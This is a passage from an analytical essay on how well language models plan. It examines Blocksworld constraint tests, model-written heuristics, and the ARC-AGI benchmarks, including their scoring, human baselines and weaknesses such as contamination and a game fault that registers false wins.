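The amount of reasoning supports the same conclusion. On successful plans, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the optimal plan, whatever the problem set. If it had been comparing many alternatives, the number of tokens per step would probably have risen as the problems grew. A step-by-step procedure would keep that number constant. The researchers favour this explanation but say they cannot rule out that Gemini was repeatedly applying a pattern.

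Their evidence against simple recall is stronger. They rewrote the problems as exercises in editing a graph, with a root node in place of the table and a "transfer node" in place of the hand. This version uses ordinary technical English, so it avoids the main objection to obfuscation. Gemini solved 14 problems from Grand Challenge, 13 from Harvest and 14 from High Towers in this form, almost the same as before, so it could apply whatever procedure it used without any mention of blocks.

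### When the usual method breaks the rules

Another way to test for planning is to forbid the obvious solution. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds rules about what may happen during a plan. A rule might require a fact to hold in every state, at some point, or at some point after another fact holds. In Blocksworld, a rule against placing a certain block on the table may invalidate the unstack-and-rebuild plan.

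A program creates the rules by finding the shortest plan for an ordinary problem, then adding rules that make the shortest plan longer but leave the problem solvable. In one example, an agent needs four actions to reach a red ball in a set of rooms when there are no extra rules. The program then requires a green door to stay locked, the agent to visit room 1, and a purple box to be in room 3 at some later time. The shortest plan now has 14 actions, because the agent has to take a different route and carry the box.

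The researchers tested 2025 models on five domains, described in English, and asked for the shortest plan. OpenAI's o3 did as follows in Blocksworld:

| Rules added | Optimal plans by o3 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

The drop is too large to be chance, even with only about 30 problems per row. It has at least two possible causes: the added rules themselves and the longer plans they require. Requiring an optimal plan also lowers the scores, but most models failed to find even a valid plan for more than half of the problems with ten rules. Some plans broke a precondition, and others ignored an added rule.

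Mantenoglou and colleagues also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The model set subgoals, looked ahead, and backtracked when it found a better order, which are all recognisable parts of planning. But it usually built one plan that obeyed the rules and then tried to shorten it, which can miss a shorter plan that starts differently. It did not keep several candidate plans open and compare them, as an optimal planner does.

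This explains how a model can score well on Corrêa and colleagues' tests and badly on these. When any valid plan counts, the model needs only one, and it can often find one with a familiar method. Added rules can rule out that method and force the model to find another. However, these results are a year old, and none comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro or a later model.

### Which part of planning has improved

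Coverage could rise because models choose better routes to the goal or because they make fewer mistakes along a route that was already easy to find. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such skills in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave small open models 1,040 questions of eight types and used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate how many underlying abilities best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers.

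Two separate abilities explained the results better than one, and strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. The first is reasoning about single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what state it leads to. The second is reasoning about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions can reach a given state, or which facts must become true in every successful plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models. If it does, much of the recent progress could consist of tracking individual actions and their effects more accurately.

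Impossible goals test the second ability directly, but coverage scores exclude them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, included ten unsolvable tasks among fifty. The models recognised them in under 10% of attempts, although the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance. Those models were already old, so the result isn't evidence against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it shows that a system can be much better at solving tasks than at recognising unsolvable ones.

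### Newer models as authors of planners

In some work with models released since the spring of 2026, the model studies a domain and writes software to do the planning instead. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for each domain and a proof that the heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal. A separate program checks the proof. Any plan that a standard search algorithm called A* finds with this heuristic is guaranteed to be optimal, because the heuristic can't make a shorter plan seem too long to explore.

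For Miconic, the model produced this estimate:

h = 2W + R + F

W is the number of passengers still waiting, R the number riding, and F the number of other floors the lift must still visit. Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, each rider has to leave, and each floor needs at least one move. Suppose an empty lift is at floor 2 and two passengers, on floors 3 and 5, both want floor 1. Then W is 2, R is 0 and F is 3, so the estimate is seven actions, which is also the length of the shortest plan.

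With these heuristics, the system found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. Much of the gain came from the Spanner problems, because the new heuristic detects when too few spanners remain within reach. Without those problems, the system still led by 209 to 191.

Pereira and colleagues also wrote three domains that had never been public. The system solved 67 of the 270 problems in these domains, and Scorpion solved 51. This result is some of the best evidence that a current model can work out the structure of an unfamiliar planning domain, since the model could not have seen a method for these domains in its training data. It is only indirect evidence about planning, because A*, not the model, finds every plan. The model also had about 70 minutes per domain, could test its code on practice problems, and tried around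 ten versions of each heuristic.

*Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) applies a similar idea to problems in which a robot has to choose both its actions and its movements. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra beat an existing planning method in 15 of the 16 environments where one was available. Claude Opus 5's programs did so in 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 9. The programs used regularities in each environment to reduce the number of choices to consider. A model that can find such a regularity and write it into a program needs to do less planning itself, so its results could improve a great deal even if its own planning did not.

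## What ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 measure

In PlanBench and the competition problems, the model receives the rules and must find a route to the goal. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must instead work out a rule from a few examples of its effects. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

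### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into the system or training it on unlimited examples. A program that plays superb chess may be unable to learn any other game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation required.

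He also gives a formal measure. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that people value more.

*Skill* is how well the system performs after learning. *Generalisation difficulty* measures, from 0 to 1, how far the final test differs from the practice. It is 0 if the simplest program that handles the practice cases also handles the test. *Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution that the system contained before it began to learn. *Experience* is the new and relevant information the system receives while learning, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing.

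Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the untrained system needs only 300 more bits to produce that program, the system's prior knowledge of the task is 0.7. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.8, the first scores 1.0 (1 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3)) and the second 0.5 (1 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8)).

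Nobody can calculate these quantities in practice, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his proposal, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence can be reduced to it.

Chollet's formula has no term for how far ahead a task requires planning. Long-term planning would affect the result only if the chosen range of tasks included some that need it, and Chollet wants that range to match what people can do. He lists planning beyond a few years among the problems that people handle badly.

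### One task, from examples to answer

Each ARC task has example pairs, usually two to five, and one or more test inputs. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The solver must produce the output grid for each test input, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Solvers originally had three attempts at each test input and now have two.

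In one of Chollet's tasks, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A version cut down to a single row might look like this, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty cell:

| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | R · · B · | · · R B · |
| Test | · B · · R | ? |

The solver has to notice that the blue cell stays where it is and the red one slides up to it. In the test, red starts on the right, so the answer is "· B R · ·". Another rule, "put red immediately to the left of blue", also fits both examples but gives "R B · · ·". People tend to prefer the first rule because they see two objects, one of which moves.

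Chollet tried to control for prior knowledge by using only ideas that he thinks people have from birth or soon after, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. To control for experience, he gave few examples and made every task different. But the published score is the percentage of tasks solved, and it isn't adjusted for prior knowledge or experience. A system that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles gets the same credit for solving the same tasks as one that has never seen such a puzzle.

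### Why a finished grid is not a plan

Neither ARC-AGI-1 nor ARC-AGI-2 tests planning in the sense defined at the start, because the solver submits a finished grid and takes no actions that change what it can do next. In Blocksworld, by contrast, putting a block in the wrong place can make the next three moves impossible. The ARC solver also has no stated goal to work towards, because finding the correct output is the whole task.

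Many ARC rules are sequences of steps, such as "crop the picture, enlarge the shapes, fit them into the holes". Chollet suggests treating ARC as *program synthesis*, the automatic search for a program that turns every example input into its output. This search resembles planning because the solver tries combinations of operations. But the score depends only on the final grid, and a solver can produce that grid without such a search.

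A few tasks come closer to testing planning. In one, a line has to turn at obstacles and reach a goal efficiently, which takes some route-finding. Chollet remarks that people can see many of the grids as the start and end of a purposeful process, even though ARC "does not feature the concept of time". Even in these tasks, the whole grid is visible from the start and nothing unexpected can happen. These benchmarks mainly test learning the rules, the first of the five things a long task requires.

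### What ARC-AGI-2 added

Programs could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks by brute force. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that the best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks, while all the entries combined solved 49%. Most of the successful programs tried combinations of ready-made grid operations until one reproduced the examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps. That would explain why the method worked, since a computer can try every combination that short.

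ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format and makes the rules more complicated. Some tasks combine several rules, as in the example of cropping, resizing and fitting shapes into holes. In others, the context decides how a rule applies: the solver stacks shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. A third group defines its own symbols, for instance a key in which the number of holes in a rectangle shows which colour to give to other shapes. The 2020 winner's program, which solves 17% of ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, solves 1.6% of ARC-AGI-2's. (The *semi-private set* consists of unpublished tasks that ARC Prize sends to commercial models for official scoring.)

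The tasks most relevant to planning require the solver to apply a rule repeatedly, with each step depending on the result of the previous one. For example, the solver might place a series of objects, where the position and direction of each one determine where the next one goes. Chollet and colleagues say it is virtually impossible to predict where a later object will go without first placing the earlier ones. The solver therefore has to track a changing state accurately, as in the PlanBench questions about the result of a sequence of actions. But the rule fixes every placement, so a solver that knows the rule has no alternatives to search through.

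The newer tasks also take people longer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third benchmark, gives averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, but the ARC-AGI-2 paper reports an average of 2.7 minutes among its human testers.

### From 3% to 95%

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers increased the scale of language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only to about 34%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at about $20,000 per task. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

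The same model solved almost nothing on ARC-AGI-2, but scores there rose much faster:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement harness | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so the series effectively starts from zero. The two late-2025 figures come from ARC Prize's (2025) review of that year's competition. GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from ARC Prize's results page, and GPT-6 Astra's comes from OpenAI's own table. The semi-private set has 120 tasks, so those last two scores differ by about three tasks.

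The harness in the third row repeatedly revises the model's attempts in response to feedback. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. ARC tasks suit this approach because the examples can serve as a partial check. A candidate program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong, although one that reproduces them may still be wrong on the test, as the row of red and blue cells shows. In most long projects, no such check is available until much later.

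### How well people do

Chollet and colleagues present ARC-AGI-2 as easy for people because at least two members of the public solved each task in the final set, though not necessarily the same two each time. The 407 testers made 13,405 attempts at test grids, including those for candidate tasks that the designers later dropped, and succeeded in 62% of them. For the tasks that remained, the paper reports a success rate of 66% across all attempts and 75% when averaged by task.

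The human success rate is probably lower on the tasks used for official scores than it is overall, because the designers put many of the easiest tasks in the public training set. A chart in the paper implies that about 4.8 people solved the typical semi-private task. ARC Prize has said that nine or ten people usually tried each one, so about half of the attempts succeeded.

Requiring two successes is also a weak guarantee that a task is easy. If only one person in nine could solve a task, two or more of nine testers would still solve it about 26% of the time. A set chosen from many candidates could therefore include quite a few tasks that most people can't solve.

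However, these averages may understate what people can do when they try. The researchers counted any look longer than five seconds as an attempt. They also paid $5 for each correct task in a 90-minute session, so testers had reason to skip hard ones. Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 show a similar gap, with two people scoring 97% and 98% on its private tasks and a larger study finding an average of 64% on its public evaluation tasks.

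GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% is far above any of the human averages for ARC-AGI-2, so the best models now seem to beat a typical person at these puzzles. The early results also look less dramatic when o3's 3% is compared with those averages of 50% or 60% rather than with 100%.

### What a very small network can do

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It did about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as some large reasoning models, though frontier language models have many thousands of times as many parameters. The network stores the puzzle, a draft answer and a block of numbers that serves as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the process.

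The Tiny Recursive Model, a small network, solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares these scores with 34.5% and 3.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini, but the comparison favors the small network. Its scores are from the public evaluation sets, while o3-mini's match ARC Prize's results on the semi-private sets, and the public set of ARC-AGI-1 is generally easier than the private one.

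The training matters as much as the design. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids. The network trained on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, but not on their test answers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that during the test, models of this kind receive the test grid and a learned code for the puzzle, and that code is their only link to the examples. The network answers 1,000 variants of the test grid and submits the most common answers.

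Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, analyzed one trained copy of the network to see where its score came from. It solved 40% of the tasks with the vote and 29.25% with a single answer. With the wrong puzzle code, or a blank one, it solved none. This doesn't count much against the network, because a person who saw only the test grid and none of the examples would fail too. It is more informative that this copy gained little from repeated revision after the first round, when accuracy was already 38.25%, and never rose above 40.5%.

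A system can therefore solve 40% of ARC-AGI-1 with no language, almost no other knowledge and very little step-by-step reasoning. This is hard to call planning, so a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1 is not evidence that a system can plan. CompressARC, an even smaller program with 76,000 parameters, solves 20% of the evaluation tasks, training each time only on the puzzle it is solving.

But large language models may solve these puzzles differently from the tiny network, since they read the examples and the test grid together and can take on a new puzzle without retraining. The tiny network also did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where rules interact, and *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that later attempts scored only in the single or low double digits on that test. Scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 must come from something these networks lack, such as better reasoning, far more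 training on similar puzzles, or both.

### The colours nobody mentioned

ARC Prize has evidence that the second of these plays a part. Its testing software sends each grid to a language model as rows of digits from 0 to 9, with no mention of ARC or colours. While working on one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta. Both match the colours ARC uses to display grids to people, which the model could not have worked out from the digits.

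Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, conclude that ARC data is well represented in what the model learned. This is *contamination* in the broad sense, the presence of test problems or their close relatives in the training data. This evidence doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden tasks, and knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a task. The model more likely benefits from familiarity with the kinds of rules ARC's designers use. Chollet and colleagues believe this helps models but can't say how much, or whether developers trained on such data deliberately.

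The hidden tasks are also only partly protected. ARC Prize has to send the semi-private set to companies' servers to score their models, so the tasks could leak. Competitors also received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks between 2020 and 2024, and could have used those scores to tune their programs.

Chollet's formula would count all this practice as prior knowledge or experience and give a lower result, but the published score doesn't account for it. The rise from 3% to 95% is therefore good evidence that models acquired the skill, but much weaker evidence that they became more efficient at acquiring new skills.

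### Correct answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get the right grid by using a rule the designer didn't intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for this in ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format. They asked three reasoning models for the output grid and the rule behind it, then judged whether each rule used the intended idea, used another pattern that happened to fit the examples, or didn't fit the examples.

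In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In other cases, an unintended rule like this produced the right answer and earned full credit.

o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles in text form, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw coloured pictures and the models saw digits, which make rules about numbers more likely. Also, about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers couldn't be classified. All three models date from 2025, so the proportions may be quite different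 for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

The same study found the opposite error when the models received the puzzles as images. o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often found the rule but got the grid wrong, partly because models had trouble reading the grid's size from an image.

Beger and colleagues also mention preliminary tests on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 themselves, which suggest that models are overfitted to the standard digits. This resembles the drop that many language models show when researchers rename the blocks and actions in Blocksworld. A model can still solve an ARC task with an unintended rule if the rule happens to work on the one grid that is scored. In a longer task, where a system has to apply what it has learned to new situations, the same mistake could spoil every later step.

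## How ARC-AGI-3 tests planning in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles of the earlier benchmarks with short video games. Each move changes what the player can do next, so a player who knows the rules faces a planning problem in the strict sense, but players are not told the rules or the goal.

### A game without instructions

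The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game allows some of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. After every action, the player sees the updated grid. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions give no advantage. ARC Prize tells an AI system little more in its prompt than that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

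In a game code-named ls20, the player moves around a map with the arrow keys. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how the levels of an early version build on one another. The first level has a key, an exit door and an object that changes the key's shape. The door opens only when the key has the right shape. The second level adds items that refill a limited supply of steps, and the third gives the key a colour as well as a shape. By the eighth level, the player can see only part of the map.

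A new player might press an arrow to see what moves, walk into unfamiliar objects to see what they do, notice that the key has changed, and guess that it should match the door. The player can plan a route only after that. From the second level on, the route may have to include a refill as well as the shape-changer, because the level restarts when the steps run out.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games are meant to test:

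- *Exploration* is taking actions in order to get information.
- *Modelling* is building an understanding of the game that predicts what will happen next.
- *Goal-setting* is working out which future state to aim for.
- *Planning and execution* is choosing a path to that state, following it, and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

ARC Prize tried to keep the games unfamiliar. The designers could use objects, simple geometry, simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals, but not letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they looked for a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If one existed, the games were probably too similar.

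### The games and their human testers

Of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize keeps the other 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. In ARC-AGI-2, the public tasks outnumbered the private ones by about ten to one and resembled them, so a developer could train a model on huge numbers of similar tasks. Practice on the public games should help less in ARC-AGI-3.

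ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. (Its separate release of human data gives 458 participants.) They made 2,893 attempts, with a median length of 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game that ARC Prize kept. Each person had one attempt per game and no instructions, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two people finished every level.

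### How the score works

ARC Prize counts the actions an AI takes to finish each level and compares the count with a human baseline. It calls the result Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Only moves in the game count, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between moves. Leaving aside a cap for very fast play, the score for a finished level is

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

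An unfinished level scores 0. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The total score is the average of all game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels, and an AI finishes four of them:

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
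| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game scores 5.5/15, or 36.7%. If the AI had matched the baseline on all four levels, it would have scored 10/15, or 66.7%. ARC Prize caps the score for a five-level game at this percentage if the AI doesn't complete the last level, however fast it plays the others. The real games have at least six levels, so an easy first level counts for even less than in this example.

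Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions heavily penalizes extra actions. An AI that takes five times as many actions as the baseline scores 4%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes the same number scores 100%. Suppose the baseline is 50 actions and three successive models need 250, 100 and 50. Going from 250 to 100 saves 150 actions but adds only 21 points, while going from 100 to 50 saves 50 actions and adds 75 points. Steady progress can therefore look like a long period of little improvement followed by a sudden jump. ARC Prize chose the square because it thought half credit was too generous for an AI that needed twice as many actions as a person.

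A system that beats the baseline earns some extra credit, but ARC Prize gives two versions of the limit. The formula in the paper caps the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 132%. The text of the paper gives the maximum as 115%. The difference affects how much good levels can make up for a bad one. If an AI beats the baseline by enough to reach the limit on the first four levels of a five-level game, then takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth, it scores 96.5% under the formula and 85% under the text. Under both versions, a game's score can't exceed 100%, and a system that never beats the baseline gets the same score.

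ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization changed the baseline after the launch. The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, so the baseline partly reflected luck. It is now the median player among those who finished the level, or the slower of the two middle players if an even number finished.

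If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 40, 55 and 70 actions, the old baseline is 24 and the new one is 40. An AI that takes 40 actions scores 36% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize says its changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. But AI scores were close to zero at the time, so the effect could be much larger for a system that finishes most levels.

### From under 1% to fewer actions than people

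ARC Prize (2026) announced ARC-AGI-3 with scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The April edition of the paper gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20.

Squaring alone can't explain scores this low; the launch models were also failing to finish most levels before they were stopped. To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the human count on a level. Any level it finishes therefore earns at least 4% of full credit, and a model that finished every level would score at least 4%. Opus 4.6's 0.50% is about what it would earn by matching the human baseline on the first level of six to ten of the 55 games and finishing nothing else.

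Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves more of the model's reasoning between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, with the second harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to solve the games might still need much more exploration than a person. It now reports that this is still true of brute-force programs, but that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

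These low action counts are better evidence of planning than a finished ARC-AGI-2 grid, because every move a player tries in the game adds to the count, and so does undoing one. A system that needs half as many actions as people must have learned the rules from few experiments and then wasted few moves. It probably worked out much of its route before moving.

ARC Prize's observation also suggests that earlier models failed mainly at understanding the games rather than at finding a route. Memory was part of the problem too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no frontier model had passed the first level of a game called cd82 with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

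The comparison with people has some weaknesses. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving actions. For a person, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it, so testers had good reason to use more actions than they needed. Astra's reasoning doesn't count towards its score, but it is expensive. The run that beat the baseline on 96.0% of levels cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. A human attempt cost ARC Prize about $13 before bonuses.

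Practice on similar games may also explain part of the rise. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems that developers have prepared specifically for ARC-AGI-3, but a developer could train a general model on large numbers of similar games, and no one could tell from the score alone. There are signs of such training on the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, but they aren't evidence that it happened with Astra. Such training should also be less useful on the hidden games, because they have different mechanics.

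### What one total leaves out

An action count combines the actions used to learn a game with those used to play it. Suppose the baseline for a level is 25 actions. One player takes 40 actions to learn the rules, then wins with an efficient ten-action plan. Another understands the level after ten actions but takes 40 more to reach the goal. Both use 50 actions and score 25%, although only the second plans badly.

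A second attempt at the same level would help separate these cases, because the player would already know the rules. ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions a player needs once the rules are clear, and uses the gap between this estimate and the best first attempts to measure how many actions exploration adds. However, RHAE depends only on the first attempt.

A score of zero is even harder to interpret. The AI may have failed to notice which object it controls, pursued the wrong goal, or run out of actions just before winning. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore weak evidence of poor planning. High scores are stronger evidence of good planning, because a system needs all four abilities to finish the later levels efficiently.

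The games are also short. Successful human attempts had a median length of 8.1 minutes, and ARC Prize cut attempts off at 30 minutes. The horizon is longer when counted in actions. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) gives human baselines of 350 to 1,843 actions for eight of the public games. But these totals cover whole games, and a player only has to plan to the end of the current level. In the game vc33, for instance, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50.

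Lessons from one level apply to later ones, so the games test whether a system can build on earlier discoveries. They are a weaker test of whether it can revise a plan, because the same action in the same state always has the same result and nothing happens while the player thinks. A plan fails only because the player misunderstood the game or made a mistake. On a month-long project, a good plan can also fail because other people change the situation. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

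### Whether people really score 100%

The claim that humans score 100% means only that at least two people finished each game. In the data that ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, players finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the completion rate for the private games is probably lower. ARC Prize also left out sessions in which people skipped through games with little effort, which probably raised the human figures.

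Under the rules for AI systems, the average person would score well below 100%. Ten people played ft09, a game with six levels. Four finished it, and the others completed 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 levels. Because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, they could have averaged at most 46%, however efficiently they played.

The baseline has a similar bias because it includes only people who finished the level. On the last level of ft09, which has the most weight, the baseline comes from the four most successful of ten players.

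ARC Prize can reply that its aim was to show that ordinary people can solve the games without training, and that two first-time successes are enough to show this. Many failures may also reflect a lack of persistence. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although testers had about 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop.

A fairer human average of 46% would still have been far above the 0.50% AI score at launch. It would also make Astra's result more impressive. Many people never finished the later levels, so beating the median finisher on nearly every level is harder than matching a typical tester.

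### Programs that search without understanding

A system can sometimes finish a level without understanding the game. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize ran a 30-day preview competition with three public and three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network that learned which actions change the picture and tried those more often. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it completed 18 levels of the hidden games and scored 12.58%, but needed 255,964 actions. In the game vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times without result before finding what it could click on.

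Rudakov and colleagues' program uses no learning. It divides each picture into single-colour patches and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It also keeps a map of every state it has reached and what each action did there. If the current state has a promising action it hasn't tried, the program tries it. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known path to a state that has one. When it runs out of promising actions, it moves on to less promising ones.

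In full eight-hour runs, this program finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it finished 19. Under the same limit, a player that chose actions purely at random finished six levels of the hidden games. A program built around GPT-4.1, which could write code to play the games, finished five.

The search program plans in a narrow sense, since it works out routes to places it has already been. But it cannot identify the goal until it reaches it by chance. Finishing a preview level was therefore poor evidence that a system had the four abilities. ARC Prize accepted that random search had worked too well on some of the games.

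ARC Prize tested each game in the full benchmark with random play. A random player was not supposed to beat any level within 50,000 steps, and every level after the first had to remain unbeaten for a million steps. In general, a random player was supposed to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The first levels are partly an exception because they serve as tutorials. For example, a random player wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

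These tests are weak evidence about systematic search, which wastes far fewer moves than random play. The limit on actions protects better against such search. If a level takes people 50 actions, an AI on the official leaderboard is allowed 250, whereas the preview rules allowed up to 96,000 per game. Searching also gets harder as levels add new elements. Rudakov and colleagues found that their program struggled from the third level of ls20 onwards because there were too many states to explore. A search program might still finish some early levels, but these count least towards the score.

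### A claim that the public games are trivial

Liew makes a stronger criticism, reporting that all 25 public games can be won without intelligent exploration: ten with a single action, five with a click after some probing, eight by repeating one action 50 to 200 times, and two by other simple means. If so, a high score on the public games would be very weak evidence of planning.

Some of Liew's own results make this hard to believe. A random player in his tests won none of the 25 games, with 200 actions in each. If it chose evenly among seven actions, it would have pressed each one nearly 30 times per game, so it should have found at least some of the one-action wins.

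Liew also describes a software fault that could explain the difference. If a program sends a click without coordinates, the game crashes and the software reports a win. This happened in 18 of the 25 games, apparently including all ten that he lists as winnable in one action. On ft09, his agent's log contained an error just before the reported win in every run he checked. A random player that clicks on actual cells would never trigger this fault. Liew separates these false wins from legitimate ones, but many of his one-action wins look like results of the same fault.

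The wins from repeated actions need another explanation. ARC Prize's random tests can't rule them out, because a random player would almost never press the same key 100 times in a row. The games' design is stronger evidence against them. Liew lists ls20 as winnable by pressing one key 129 times. Unless the game has changed completely since the preview, the player would have to change the in-game key's shape and reach the door on every level while moving in only one direction. He also reports winning bp35, which only two of 14 people finished, by pressing one key about 20 times. The software may have reported false wins here too, or counted a single level as a whole game.

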